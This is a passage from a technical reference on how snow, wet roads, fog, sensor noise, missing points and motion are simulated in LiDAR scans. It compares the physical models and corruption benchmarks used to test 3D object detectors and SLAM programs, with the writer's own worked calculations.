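Snowfall rates usually lie between 0 and 2.5 mm/h, but the amount of snow in the air also depends on how fast it falls. One of the paper's eight settings is 2.5 mm/h falling at 1.6 m/s, and another is 1 mm/h falling at 0.2 m/s. Despite its lower rate, the second setting has 3.2 times as much snow in the air (calculated for this reference), because slower flakes stay there longer. A severity scale in mm/h therefore needs a fall speed as well.

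The diameters follow an exponential distribution that Gunn and Marshall published in 1958. Its parameter depends on an equivalent rain rate, which Hahner and colleagues compute as

r_rain = (r / (487 · w · D₀ · v))^(3/2)

where D₀ is the average flake diameter. The pseudo-code in the supplement has an exponent of 2/3, but the rates in its table fit 3/2. The two settings above correspond to rain of 35 and 200 mm/h. At 35 mm/h, the standard form of Gunn and Marshall's law gives an average diameter of 2.2 mm (calculated for this reference).

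### One flake in front of a car

Suppose a beam hits a car door squarely at 30 m. The door has a reflectivity of 0.3, and one flake, 3 mm wide in the slice, is in the way at a distance of R₁ metres. Hahner and colleagues use a beam of 3 milliradians, which is 3R₁ mm wide at the flake, so the flake blocks 1/R₁ of it. Leaving out the common factor C · P₀, the two peaks are

P_flake = 0.9 / R₁³

P_car = 0.3 · (1 − 1/R₁) / 30²

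The table gives the results for four distances (calculated for this reference).

| Distance of the flake | Share of beam blocked | Flake's peak, × 10⁻⁴ | Car's peak, × 10⁻⁴ | Recorded point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20% | 72 | 2.7 | flake |
| 10 m | 10% | 9.0 | 3.0 | flake |
| 15 m | 6.7% | 2.7 | 3.1 | car |
| 20 m | 5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | car |

The snowflake's peak is higher than the car's up to a distance of 14.3 m, or 20.4 m if the car is dark, with a reflectivity of 0.1. Beyond that distance, the car keeps its point, and the point's intensity drops only by the amount the flake takes from the beam.

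Because the pulse has a length, echoes that arrive close together also combine. Two such flakes side by side in the beam, at 16 and 16.3 m, would each return a weaker echo than the car. Their combined echo peaks at 4.2, above the car's 2.9, and the scan gains a false point between them. A flake just in front of the car can also distort the car's echo. At 0.75 m in front of the door, it pulls the recorded point about 5 cm towards the sensor (calculated for this reference). LISA compares single echoes, so it simulates neither effect.

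The flat slice exaggerates how much light a flake blocks and reflects. A flake that covers a tenth of the beam's width covers only a hundredth of its cross-section, but in the slice it blocks and reflects a tenth of the light. If this fraction were calculated from area, as in LISA, the 3 mm flake's reflection would be weaker than the car's once the flake was more than 7.2 m from the sensor, instead of 14.3 m. A full cone also contains more flakes than a slice, which partly offsets the difference. At 2.5 mm/h and 1.6 m/s, and with snow a tenth as dense as water, a flake would replace the car's point in roughly 15% of beams in the slice and 9% in a cone (calculated for this reference). The simplification therefore probably produces too many false points and places some of them too far from the sensor.

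### How LISA's snow differs

Kilic and colleagues simulate snow with almost the same algorithm they use for rain, but with a different size distribution. The algorithm multiplies the intensity of every surviving point by exp(−2αR), whether or not a sampled flake is in its beam. The model of Hahner and colleagues leaves a point unchanged if its beam meets no flake. At the setting above, about 86% of beams to an object at 10 m and 29% of beams to an object at 30 m meet no flake (calculated for this reference).

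The average loss differs too. In the slices, flakes block about 5% of the light on the way to an object at 30 m. LISA's check formula for rain gives a loss of 18% at the equivalent 35 mm/h (calculated for this reference). Most of the gap arises because Hahner and colleagues count only light that a flake blocks on the way out, whereas LISA counts losses in both directions and also treats light deflected by diffraction as lost. Each of LISA's two additions roughly doubles the loss.

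The choice of model determines how simulated snow changes the points on distant objects. LISA's snow dims the whole background smoothly and deletes points whose echo falls below the detection limit. The snow algorithm printed in Hahner and colleagues' paper has no such limit, so it moves and dims points but does not delete them. Neither model adds points to beams that had no return in clear weather.

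Hahner and colleagues found that the Velodyne in STF has an effective range of 80 m, compared with 120 m in its manual. Using 80 m in LISA would make its detection limit 2.25 times as high (calculated for this reference), so LISA would delete far more points.

Detectors do at least as well in LISA's simulated snow as in its simulated rain. Kilic and colleagues tested three detectors on KITTI scans with each type of weather added, drawing the precipitation rates from the same distribution. On moderately difficult cars, PV-RCNN scored 56.31 AP in rain and 56.32 in snow, and the other two detectors scored higher in snow than in rain, though Kilic and colleagues describe snow as scattering more light.

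### Wet roads

Snowfall often leaves the road wet. A friction sensor on the STF car measured at least 0.05 mm of water in more than 35% of all frames. Hahner and colleagues consider that depth enough to change the intensity of road points significantly, so they add a second model that changes only points on the ground.

The program first fits a plane to points near road height, 10 to 70 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side. It treats every point within 0.5 m of this plane as road. Under the rule as printed, the tyres and lower bodywork of other cars also count as road.

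The rest is the optics of a thin film of water on a rough surface. A beam arrives at an angle β from the vertical, and Snell's law gives its angle β′ in the water:

sin β′ = (n_air / n_water) · sin β

The Fresnel equations give the shares of light that pass through the water's surface and that bounce off it. The light that enters the water hits the asphalt, which scatters a share ρ₀ of it. Some of this leaves the water, and the underside of the surface sends the rest back down to the asphalt, where the process repeats. The sum of all the rounds is

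T_total = T_air · ρ₀ · T_water / (1 − ρ₀ R_water)

T_air is the share of light that enters the water, T_water is the share that leaves it again, and R_water is the share that the underside of the water's surface reflects. These shares depend on the laser's polarisation, which manufacturers do not publish, so Hahner and colleagues take the larger of the two possible values.

A real road is rough, and shallow water fills only part of its texture. The model mixes the dry and wet values according to γ, the depth of the water divided by the depth of this texture, or tread, with a maximum of 1:

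ρ_wet = (1 − γ) · ρ₀ + γ · T_total

The published formula also divides T_total by cos β. This division would make a soaked road at 20 m about three times as bright as a dry one (calculated for this reference), so it is probably a mistake. Without the division, the formula gives the loss that Hahner and colleagues describe. For a sensor 1.55 m above asphalt with a reflectivity of 0.2, a fully soaked road returns 54% of its dry intensity at 10 m, 24% at 20 m and 8% at 40 m (calculated for this reference).

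Hahner and colleagues set the tread depth to 1.2 mm and draw water depths between 0.1 and 1.2 mm, mostly shallow. In a real highway recording that they show for comparison, the water was 0.53 mm deep. This gives a γ of 0.44, and the road at 40 m keeps about 60% of its intensity (calculated for this reference). The program then compares each point's new intensity with the noise floor at that distance, which it estimates from the echoes in the scan, and deletes the point if its intensity is not above the floor. Distant road points disappear first because their echoes are already weak and the beam hits the water at a shallower angle.

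The model does not trace the light that bounces off the water any further. On a real road, some of that light could hit another car and return to the sensor.

### Fog

Fog consists of so many tiny drops that placing them individually would be pointless. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use the same convolution as the later snow paper but treat fog as a continuous "soft" target that fills the air up to the object. The object itself is the "hard" target. The received power is the sum of the two:

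P_fog(R) = exp(−2αR₀) · P_clear(R) + P_soft(R)

The first term is the object's clear-air echo, weakened by fog on the way out and back. The extinction coefficient α is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. In dense fog with a visibility of 50 m, α is 0.06 per metre, about 40 times LISA's value for rain of 10 mm/h, and a car 30 m away returns only 2.7% of its clear-air echo (calculated for this reference).

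The second term adds up the light scattered back by all the fog between the sensor and the object:

P_soft(R) = C P₀ b ∫₀^(2τ) sin²(πt / 2τ) · exp(−2αx) · ξ(x) / x² dt, with x = R − ct/2 and x ≤ R₀

Here b is the share of light that fog scatters back per metre, which the paper sets to 0.046 divided by the visibility. The integral has no closed form, so the program evaluates it numerically in steps of 10 cm. The fog's echo peaks a few metres from the sensor, because the factor 1/x² is larger for nearer fog but ξ removes the very nearest. If this peak is higher than the object's, the program moves the point to the fog peak. The moved points would otherwise all lie on a circle around the car, so the program multiplies each one's distance by a random factor between 1/2 and 2.

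This explains why, in one STF scene recorded in real fog, false points from the fog appear almost only on the right side of the road, where the land is open. On the left is a hill, close enough that its weakened echo is still stronger than the fog's. Any echoes from the open side come from too far away to be stronger than the fog's.

In the program, an object's brightness does not affect whether its echo is stronger than the fog's. The program calculates the laser's strength from each point's stored intensity, assuming the same reflectivity for every object. Hahner and colleagues chose this reflectivity by hand so that the results resembled intensities in real fog. The stored intensity then multiplies both echoes and cancels out of the comparison, so only distance determines which is stronger. At a visibility of 50 m, the fog's echo is stronger for objects beyond about 35 m, assuming that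 the beam and the receiver's view fully overlap from 1 m onwards. At a visibility of 600 m, that distance is more than 200 m, so light fog produces no false points within the sensor's range (calculated for this reference).

The pulse width is also uncertain. For the Velodyne in the same dataset, the fog paper assumes 20 nanoseconds and the snow paper assumes 10. The longer pulse stretches each echo to 6 m and lets more fog contribute to a single peak.

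Bijelic and colleagues' earlier fog model, described in the section on rain, dims the points in a similar way. But Hahner and colleagues found that it produces visible fog points only when visibility is below about 25 m, whereas real scans contain them in thinner fog. Kilic and colleagues simulate fog by running LISA without its random drops, so points can disappear but no false ones appear. Hahner and colleagues' fog algorithm, as printed, deletes no points. Simulated dense fog can therefore produce either a scan with a dense cluster of false points around the car or one that is empty beyond a certain distance.

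No standard has emerged since. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) divides current methods into physical, probabilistic and learned, and describes the physical ones as the easiest to interpret and control. Probabilistic methods delete or move points with a probability that depends on distance, without computing any echo. One recent method, LiDARWeather, shifts selected points at random and uses reinforcement learning to train a network to choose which points to remove.

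### Snow on the ground, and newer snow models

None of these models adds the snow lying on cars and roads, which Yang and Bos suspect matters more than falling snow. A falling flake only interrupts an existing beam, but a layer of snow changes the shape and reflectivity of every surface it covers, so simulating it would also require identifying those surfaces. Hahner and colleagues also leave out the snow that cars whirl up behind them on highways.

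The models published in 2025 and 2026 mostly change how flakes and intensities are generated. *DenoiseCP-Net* (July 2025) applies the ray-tracing method of Teufel and colleagues to snow, with adjusted thresholds for moving and deleting points. It takes flake sizes from Gunn and Marshall's distribution, as revised by Sekhon and Srivastava. This distribution describes the drops that flakes melt into, so the program enlarges each diameter by a factor between 1 for wet, compact snow and 5 for dry, branching flakes. Hahner and colleagues use no such factor but get a similar effect by using the equivalent rain rate instead of the snowfall rate. For snowfall of 2.5 mm/h at 1.6 m/s, this makes the flakes 3.5 times as wide (calculated for this reference).

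*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (April 2026) treats snow the same way as rain, except that its network learned the intensities from 5,000 snowy frames of CADC. Even for snow, the physical formula that guides the training contains the attenuation of rain at 30 mm/h. Because CADC was recorded in real winters, the network may learn the brightness of snow-covered surfaces, but the simulation doesn't change the shapes of the cars and the road. The researchers have announced versions of KITTI with simulated snow and rain.

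Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WeatherGen*, generate entire scans with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data step by step. There are too few real snowy scans to train it from scratch, so they first train it on clear scans altered by a simple program. The program randomly drops points, especially distant ones, and adds noise, with some of its settings learned from data. They then continue training the diffusion model on real scans of snow, fog and rain from STF.

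Wu and colleagues compared their generated scans with scans from real weather by using a network to summarise each scan as a list of features, then measuring the distance between the features of 200 generated and 200 real scans. For snow, the distance was 59, compared with 106 for Hahner and colleagues' simulation. For fog, the distances were almost equal, at 314 and 319 respectively. The comparison favours the learned model because it had trained on other scans from the same dataset, so it could learn the dataset's streets and sensor as well as its weather.

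A stress test that uses generated scans also has no snow-free version of each scene for comparison, because the network generates the street and the snow together. The scans also come without labels, so Wu and colleagues had to use a labelling tool to draw the boxes for their 256 scans of each kind of weather.

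## How are sensor noise and missing points simulated?

Programs that simulate sensor faults mostly move, add or delete points, with a chosen number setting the strength, whereas the rain, snow and fog models start from the physics of the beam. Li and colleagues defined many of these operations for KITTI in 2022. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) added crosstalk, sunlight and motion errors, and *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added dirty sensors and dark cars. Some of the operations only loosely resemble the real faults they simulate.

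### Along the beam, or in x, y and z

The direction of each laser is known, so a timing error moves a point only along its beam. To simulate this, Li and colleagues convert each point to spherical coordinates (range, azimuth and elevation), change only the range, and convert back. For noise on the surfaces of objects, they add a separate error to each point's x, y and z coordinates.

Suppose a beam with an azimuth of 30° and an elevation of −2° hits a car 40 m away. The table shows the point after a range error of 7 cm, and after errors of 5, −4 and 3 cm in x, y and z, which also move it 7 cm (calculated for this reference).

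| | x | y | z | Range | Azimuth | Elevation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded point | 34.62 m | 19.99 m | −1.40 m | 40.00 m | 30.00° | −2.00° |
| Range error | 34.68 m | 20.02 m | −1.40 m | 40.07 m | 30.00° | −2.00° |
| Errors in x, y and z | 34.67 m | 19.95 m | −1.37 m | 40.02 m | 29.91° | −1.96° |

The second error moves the point off its beam, to an elevation where the sensor may have no laser. Noise in x, y and z also thickens every surface equally, while the effect of range noise depends on the angle at which the beam meets the surface. If a beam meets the side of a car at 80° from the perpendicular, a range error of 10 cm moves the point mostly along the metal and only 1.7 cm off it (calculated for this reference).

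Li and colleagues attribute noise on objects to rough surfaces and dark covers. Range noise would be a better match here as well, because the sensor also measures those surfaces along the beam, and a weak echo from dark paint causes a timing error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (Yang, Pham and Yang, 2024) interprets noise in x, y and z as vibration or rotation of the sensor. This fits poorly because the simulated errors are equally large at every distance and independent from point to point, whereas a tilt of 0.1° moves a point at 10 m by 1.7 cm and a point at 40 m by 7 cm (calculated for this reference), and moves neighbouring points together.

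### How the noise compares with real sensors

Li and colleagues simulate sensor noise with three distributions. Uniform noise spreads the errors evenly between two limits. Gaussian noise makes small errors the most common, and impulse noise shifts a few points by a fixed distance and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the settings for severity levels 1 to 5.

| Noise | Range noise on the whole scan | Noise in x, y and z on objects |
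|---|---|---|
| Uniform, limits | ±4 to ±20 cm | ±2 to ±10 cm |
| Gaussian, standard deviation | 4 to 12 cm | 2 to 6 cm |
| Impulse | ±20 cm on 1/30 to 1/10 of the points | ±10 cm on 1/30 to 1/10 of the points |

At level 5, Gaussian object noise moves a point by a root mean square of 10.4 cm, close to the 12 cm of the range noise (calculated for this reference). The object noise is half as strong along each axis, but it acts on three axes.

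For a sensor of the type used in KITTI, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3* data sheet gives a typical accuracy of ±2 cm for at least 80% of the lasers and 5 cm or better for the rest. *LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert et al., 2020) lists ten sensors from four manufacturers, all with headline accuracies of ±2 or ±3 cm. The Gaussian levels thus range from two to six times the usual figure for KITTI's sensor. As in LISA, the added noise also comes on top of the sensor's own error, so most of the scale represents a defective sensor.

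Adding noise of the same size at every distance exaggerates the error most on nearby cars, because real sensor error generally grows with distance. Carballo and colleagues report that Ouster states an accuracy of ±1.5 cm at 2 to 20 m and ±10 cm beyond 60 m. They also measured the distance to targets up to 180 m away and found that errors generally grew with distance, although some sensors had trouble measuring highly reflective targets at close range.

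Dong and colleagues start lower, adding Gaussian noise of 2 to 10 cm to the points' coordinates, and use the same figures for uniform noise. They justify this by the inaccuracy of LiDAR ranging. The lowest level, 2 cm, is a realistic size, but the errors point in the wrong directions, because ranging error moves a point only along the beam.

### Points that should not be there

Li and colleagues simulate dust and other floating particles by scattering extra points evenly through the space that the scan covers. They add 1/45 to 1/20 of the number of points in the scan, or about 2,900 to 6,500 for a KITTI scan of 130,000 points. Real particles show up mostly near the sensor, but if the scan covers a square 160 m wide, only about 1.2% of the scattered points lie within 10 m of the car (calculated for this reference). Some scattered points also land behind walls or below the road, where no beam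 could reach them.

A second operation, upsampling, adds points near existing ones, offset by up to 10 cm along each axis. It copies a tenth of the points at level 1 and half at level 5. A sensor that emits a fixed number of pulses and keeps one echo from each cannot gain points like this. Velodyne offers a mode that keeps two echoes, which raises the output to about 2.2 million points per second, but both echoes of a pulse lie on the same beam. Upsampling is best understood as a test of whether a detector depends on point density.

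Crosstalk occurs when a sensor picks up a pulse from another car's LiDAR and treats it as its own echo, which gives a false distance along the beam. Dong and colleagues simulate this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 m to between 0.4% and 2% of the points. If the noise acts on each axis, nearly all the affected points leave their beams, and half move more than 4.6 m (calculated for this reference). Kong and colleagues explain that crosstalk often creates points in the area between the sensors, but they also simulate it by scattering points around their original positions. If the figures in the appendix to *Robo3D* (2023) are fractions, the affected share is 0.6% to 1% for KITTI and Waymo, and 3% to 12% for nuScenes. As printed, the appendix's formula adds the same random offset to the intensity as to the coordinates, although intensity is not a distance.

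Intensity matters in real crosstalk. *SSCATeR* (2025) describes tests on detectors trained to find drones. Direct crosstalk, where the pulse travels straight from one sensor to the other, produced much more interference than indirect crosstalk, where the pulse first reflects off something. But the direct points were far brighter than the drone points in the training data, while the indirect points were about as bright as a drone. One of the detectors, Aerial-PointPillars, produced fewer false detections from direct crosstalk (12) than from indirect crosstalk (21). A simulation that only moves points cannot reproduce this difference.

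Dong and colleagues simulate strong sunlight in almost the same way as crosstalk, adding noise of 2 m to 1% to 5% of the points. They describe the noise as affecting points "along the sun direction", but they give settings only for its size and the share of points affected. Li and colleagues simulate strong sunlight by adding range noise to the whole scan.

An experiment by Carballo and colleagues suggests that missing points matter more than false ones in strong light. They drove a car towards a 6 kW xenon lamp in a weather chamber. Forty metres from the lamp, the light at the sensor reached 200,000 lux, which they equate with full sunlight at noon. Around there, the sensors recorded almost nothing from the targets, the road or the wall ahead, and the points returned once the light weakened. The test was extreme, because sunlight near the horizon is weaker than this. The result still fits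 the physics, since sunlight adds noise that hides weak echoes. Carballo and colleagues also mention serious noise from strong light, so a realistic simulation would probably delete many points and add some false ones along the beams.

None of the three benchmarks includes false points from internal glare or mirror reflections. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) studies glare in compact solid-state LiDARs, which have an array of pixels instead of a rotating head. Light from a bright or retroreflective surface scatters inside the sensor and reaches pixels that should not receive it. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) studies ghost points, which arise when light takes an indirect path via glass or another reflective surface. Both remove the false points using data from before the sensor forms its point cloud. Adding such points to an ordinary recording would require knowledge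 of the sensor's optics or of every reflective surface nearby.

### Missing points

The table lists the main operations that delete points, with settings from mildest to strongest. N is the number of points in the scan.

| Operation | Benchmark | Named cause | What the program deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam deletion | Li and colleagues | failing laser | N/100 to N/3 points, at random |
| Density decrease | Dong and colleagues | missing points seen in datasets | 6% to 30% of points, at random |
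| Layer deletion | Li and colleagues | failing laser | 3 to 19 of 64 scan layers |
| Missing beams | Kong and colleagues | dust and insects on the sensor | probably 16 to 48 of 64 beams |
| Cutout | Li and colleagues | objects hiding each other | the 100 nearest neighbours of N/2000 to N/600 points |
| Cutout | Dong and colleagues | no echo from an area such as a puddle | 2 to 10 groups of N/50 points |
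| Local density decrease | Li and colleagues | objects hiding each other | 75% of the 100 nearest neighbours of N/300 to N/100 points |
| Lost field of view | Dong and colleagues | a blocked view | everything outside ±105° to ±45° |
| Incomplete echo | Kong and colleagues | dark paint | 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles |

Despite its name, beam deletion removes individual points from across the scan. This is only a geometric approximation of a failed laser, which would remove a whole layer. Layer deletion is much closer to that failure because it divides the vertical angles into 64 equal slices and deletes the points in some of them, though real lasers may not be evenly spaced.

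At level 5, random deletion and layer deletion remove similar shares of the scan, 33% and 30%, but they affect distant cars differently. The layers of KITTI's sensor are about 0.4° apart, so a car 1.5 m tall spans only two or three of them at 80 m. If it spans two, layer deletion removes both, and so every point on the car, in 8.5% of cases. Random deletion almost never removes all of the dozen or so points on such a car (calculated for this reference).

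For missing beams, *Robo3D* lists the numbers of dropped beams as 48, 32 and 16, from light to heavy. These are probably the numbers of beams that remain, since otherwise the heaviest level would drop the fewest. Removing whole beams is an imperfect way to simulate dirt. If the sensor's cover does not turn with the lasers, an insect on it blocks a small patch of directions, affecting several beams but only over part of the circle.

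The two cutout operations remove similar shares of the scan, up to 17% and 20% if the holes do not overlap. But in a scan of 130,000 points, Li and colleagues cut 65 to 217 small holes, while Dong and colleagues cut a few holes of 2,600 points each (calculated for this reference), large enough to remove a whole car. Neither method reproduces the shape of the gap left when one object hides another. A van, for example, hides everything in a wedge behind it and adds its own points in front. The simulated holes can also appear anywhere in the scan, whereas the gaps caused by puddles are on the road.

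Li and colleagues also increase the point density locally by fitting a curved surface to a neighbourhood of 100 points and adding 100 new points to that surface. None of the faults they list would clearly produce this increase.

One method removes points from an object by erasing the 20 nearest neighbours of one to five of its points. A car with 500 points loses up to a fifth of them, but a car with 80 points can lose them all (calculated for this reference). The same severity level can therefore remove a larger share of the points on a far car, which has fewer of them, than on a near one. Dong and colleagues avoid this by removing between 30% and 70% of the points within a ball on the object.

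The incomplete echo corruption has a sound physical basis, because dark paint reflects little of the laser's near-infrared light. However, the program removes points from every vehicle, whatever its colour or distance. Under LISA's detection limit, with a maximum range of 120 m, a surface with a reflectivity of 0.05 that faces the beam is detectable only up to 28 m (calculated for this reference). A black car 15 m away should therefore keep most of its points, but this corruption removes at least three quarters of them.

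Simulating a lost field of view keeps 58% of the 360° scan at level 1 and 25% at level 5. Dong and colleagues don't apply this to KITTI, where detectors usually use only the 90° in front of the car. On the other datasets, they keep the labels of objects missing from the scan because detectors that also use cameras can still find them. This puts LiDAR-only detectors at a disadvantage.

Besides sensor faults, Kong and colleagues simulate a change of sensor. Their program drops whole beams and then keeps every second point on the rest. If 48, 32 or 16 of 64 beams remain, the scan keeps about 38%, 25% or 13% of its points (calculated for this reference). This avoids comparing two datasets with different labels, but it reproduces only the other sensor's lower density and cannot add angles that the original scan lacks. According to the specifications that Carballo and colleagues list, the 32-beam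 sensor of nuScenes covers from 10.67° above the horizon to 30.67° below it, while a 64-beam sensor of KITTI's type covers only from 2° above to 24.8° below.

### Moving sensors and moving cars

At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m during one turn of its LiDAR, so the sensor measures the first and last points of a scan from different positions. Datasets normally correct for this using the car's measured motion.

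*Robo3D* simulates motion blur by adding independent Gaussian noise to the x, y and z of every point. Real motion shifts neighbouring points almost equally. At 50 km/h, the shifts of two points recorded 1° apart differ by 0.4 cm. With simulated noise of 8 cm, the middle level for KITTI, they typically differ by 11 cm on each axis (calculated for this reference). The noise therefore roughens surfaces that real motion would bend or stretch. Its strength is also somewhat arbitrary. *Robo3D* uses 4 to 10 cm for detection on KITTI but 20 to 30 cm for SemanticKITTI, which labels the individual points of scans from the same sensor.

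Dong and colleagues simulate a failed correction instead. They add Gaussian noise to the rotation and translation matrices that describe the car's pose. From level 1 to level 5, the noise rises from 0.02 to 0.10 for rotation and from 0.002 to 0.010 for translation. If it is added directly to the matrix entries, the rotation noise moves a point 40 m ahead by about 0.8 m on each axis at level 1 and 4 m at level 5. The translation noise moves it by only about 1 cm or less, assuming the unit is metres, so almost all of the severity comes from rotation (calculated for this reference). Such noise keeps neighbouring points together, as a real pose error would, but it also distorts the scene slightly because the noisy matrix is no longer a pure rotation. KITTI lacks the position and time data needed for this test, so Dong and colleagues apply it only to other datasets.

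The program also simulates fast-moving objects. It divides each object into three parts, leaves the first in place, and moves the second forward by half a set distance and the third by the full distance. That distance rises from 0.2 at level 1 to 0.6 at level 5 (presumably in metres). A sensor that turns ten times a second takes about 6 milliseconds to sweep across a 4 m car seen from the side at 10 m. At a relative speed of 108 km/h, the car moves 19 cm in that time, which is close to the level 1 shift. The level 5 shift would require a relative speed of roughly 340 km/h (calculated for this reference). Shifts that large are more plausible when a detector merges several scans into one point cloud.

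### Unusual shapes

Some operations change an object's shape and represent neither weather nor a sensor fault. Li and colleagues intend them to cover objects that are rare in the training data, such as flat sports cars, round vintage cars and pedestrians who bend over.

Shear slants the points on an object:

x′ = x + a·y + b·z

y′ = c·x + y + d·z

z′ = z

The four coefficients have random signs, and their sizes increase from 0–0.10 at level 1 to 0.20–0.30 at level 5. With c = 0.25, the two ends of a 4 m car move 50 cm sideways in opposite directions, so the car becomes a parallelogram when seen from above. With b = 0.25, its roof shifts 38 cm relative to the wheels (calculated for this reference). The slant with height reasonably imitates a leaning pedestrian, but real cars don't have a parallelogram shape from above. The matrix that Dong and colleagues print for their shear also changes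 the heights. At level 5, it can raise or lower a front bumper 2 m from the car's centre by 60 cm (calculated for this reference).

Free-form deformation bends an object smoothly. The program encloses the object in a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 control points, shifts these at random and moves the object's points along with the grid. The limit of the distortion rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Scaling, the most realistic of the deformations, stretches or shrinks one dimension by 4% to 20%. At level 5, a 4 m car ends up between 3.2 and 4.8 m long, which is still an ordinary size.

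Li and colleagues also rotate objects by up to 10° and move them by up to about 1 m. The new position is normal, but the points still show the surfaces the sensor scanned before the move, and the empty area behind the object stays where it was.

They describe adjusting the labelled boxes after scaling, rotation and translation, but mention no adjustment after shear or free-form deformation. A detector may therefore lose AP for drawing a box that fits the deformed points. This matters because, in their tests, these two deformations reduced AP more than any noise or density operation.

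### Adding time: the framework of December 2025

Programs for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) build a map while tracking the sensor's position in it. They align each scan with earlier ones, so errors in timing and motion affect them directly. Yang, Pham and Yang had already applied operations like those of Li and colleagues to programs that track a car's motion, and position errors rose from 0.5% to more than 80%. Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, went further by using the time stamp of each point. Their program distorts a scan as motion would:

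p′ = R(Δt)·p + v·Δt

Here p is the recorded point, Δt the time since the scan began, v the sensor's velocity and R the rotation it has completed by then. If a sensor moves at 10 m/s and turns at 20° per second, the first points of a scan stay in place. A point recorded 0.1 seconds later shifts by 1 m from the translation, plus 1.4 m from the rotation if it is 40 m away (calculated for this reference). The shift grows smoothly through the scan, which the jitter in *Robo3D* cannot reproduce.

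The program's other operations are familiar ones, such as deleting about 15% to 40% of the points, narrowing the field of view by roughly 10° to 40°, cutting out spherical patches and keeping only every second or third point. It also adds noise of 1 to 5 cm. This range is much closer to the data sheets than that of Li and colleagues, but the noise is again added in x, y and z. The program can apply several disturbances in sequence, and it takes less than 20 milliseconds per scan, which is fast enough for use on a live sensor.

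Felix and colleagues tested five SLAM programs with a rotating Ouster sensor and two solid-state Livox sensors, at four severity levels. In one indoor recording with the Livox Avia, the position error of one program, S-FAST-LIO, rose from 0.44 m at the lightest level to 6.25 m at the most extreme. With the Livox Mid-360, it stayed at about 4 cm. Felix and colleagues credit the Mid-360's non-repeating scan pattern and even coverage. Its full-circle view probably helps too, since the Avia covers only the area in front of it. Outdoors, error did not always increase with severity. With the Ouster sensor, the error of another program, FAST-LIO2, fell from 0.60 m at the lightest level to 0.42 m at the most extreme.

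"Sensor-aware" mainly means that the program preserves each sensor's scan pattern and timing. It uses the same severity levels for all three sensors. Felix and colleagues chose not to model fog or rain so that the program would work with any sensor. Its basic random deletion therefore removes points from near and far surfaces alike, whereas fog would remove distant points first.

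## How are corruption types and severities organised into a benchmark?

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of corruptions, each at a few set strengths, to the scans of an existing dataset. A formula then turns the AP values into a summary score. The three main LiDAR benchmarks, from 2022 and 2023, use different corruptions, strengths and formulas, so their scores cannot be compared with each other.

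### Origins in image and single-object tests

The format comes from image classification. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and snow to photographs, at five severity levels each. ModelNet40-C (2022) applied the same format to point clouds of single objects, such as a chair or an aeroplane. According to *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025), ModelNet40-C has five noise, five density and five shape corruptions. Applying each corruption at five levels to 2,468 test objects produces 185,100 point clouds.

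ModelNet40-C consists of single objects, so it cannot test a detector, which has to locate objects in a scene. The driving benchmark of Li and colleagues still includes 11 of the 15 corruptions in ModelNet40-C, among them shear and free-form deformation. Distorted shapes are a natural test for a classifier, which only has to name an object, but they take up as many places on the driving benchmark's list as rain and snow.

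### Three benchmarks

| | Li and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | *Robo3D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Corruptions | 25 | 27 (24 on KITTI) | 8 |
| Categories | weather, noise, density, transformation | weather, sensor, motion, object, alignment | severe weather, external disturbances, internal sensor failure |
| Severity levels above clean | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Source of the scans | KITTI | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo |
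| Sensors | LiDAR | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR |

Li and colleagues sort corruptions mainly by how they change the points. Thirteen are scene-level (three weather, five noise and five density) and twelve are object-level (four noise, three density and five transformations).

Dong and colleagues group corruptions by source: four come from weather, ten from the sensors, three from motion, eight from objects, and two from the alignment of LiDAR and camera. Several affect only the camera or only detectors that use both sensors, so a LiDAR-only detector is tested on 19 corruptions on KITTI and 21 on nuScenes. They therefore advise against comparing averages between different kinds of detector.

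*Robo3D* has the shortest list of corruptions. Its weather group includes fog, snow and wet ground, but not falling rain. Its external disturbances are motion blur and missing beams, and its last group contains crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. An average over "weather" therefore covers different conditions in each benchmark. Dong and colleagues include strong sunlight in their weather group, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as one possible cause of range noise.

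Dong and colleagues and *Robo3D* both call their altered datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which adds to the confusion. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits both teams with introducing KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, as if these were one set of data. A score on KITTI-C is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which team's version was used.

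### Counting the examples

The benchmark of Li and colleagues has 1,122,150 examples (7,481 scans × 25 corruptions × 6 severity levels). This total counts level 0, the clean scan, once per corruption, so it includes 25 copies of the clean dataset (187,025 examples) and 935,125 corrupted scans (calculated for this reference).

The tests use even fewer scans, because Li and colleagues train their detectors on the clean training part of KITTI and test them on the corrupted validation part. Dong and colleagues give the usual size of the validation part as 3,769 scans, which would give Li and colleagues 471,125 corrupted test scans. By the same arithmetic, Dong and colleagues' own KITTI-C has 452,280 (calculated for this reference). *Robo3D* reports 90,456 for its version (3,769 × 8 × 3), excluding clean scans.

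The corrupted scans all show the same 3,769 moments on the same streets, so even a large total adds no new traffic. Vehicle types that are rare in the original scans remain rare in the corrupted ones.

The clean level is not always free of real disturbances either. Dong and colleagues apply their corruptions to every validation scan, including the few that already contain a real disturbance, because separating those out would take too much work. About a fifth of the labelled frames in nuScenes show rain, so some of the simulated snow is added to scans recorded in real rain.

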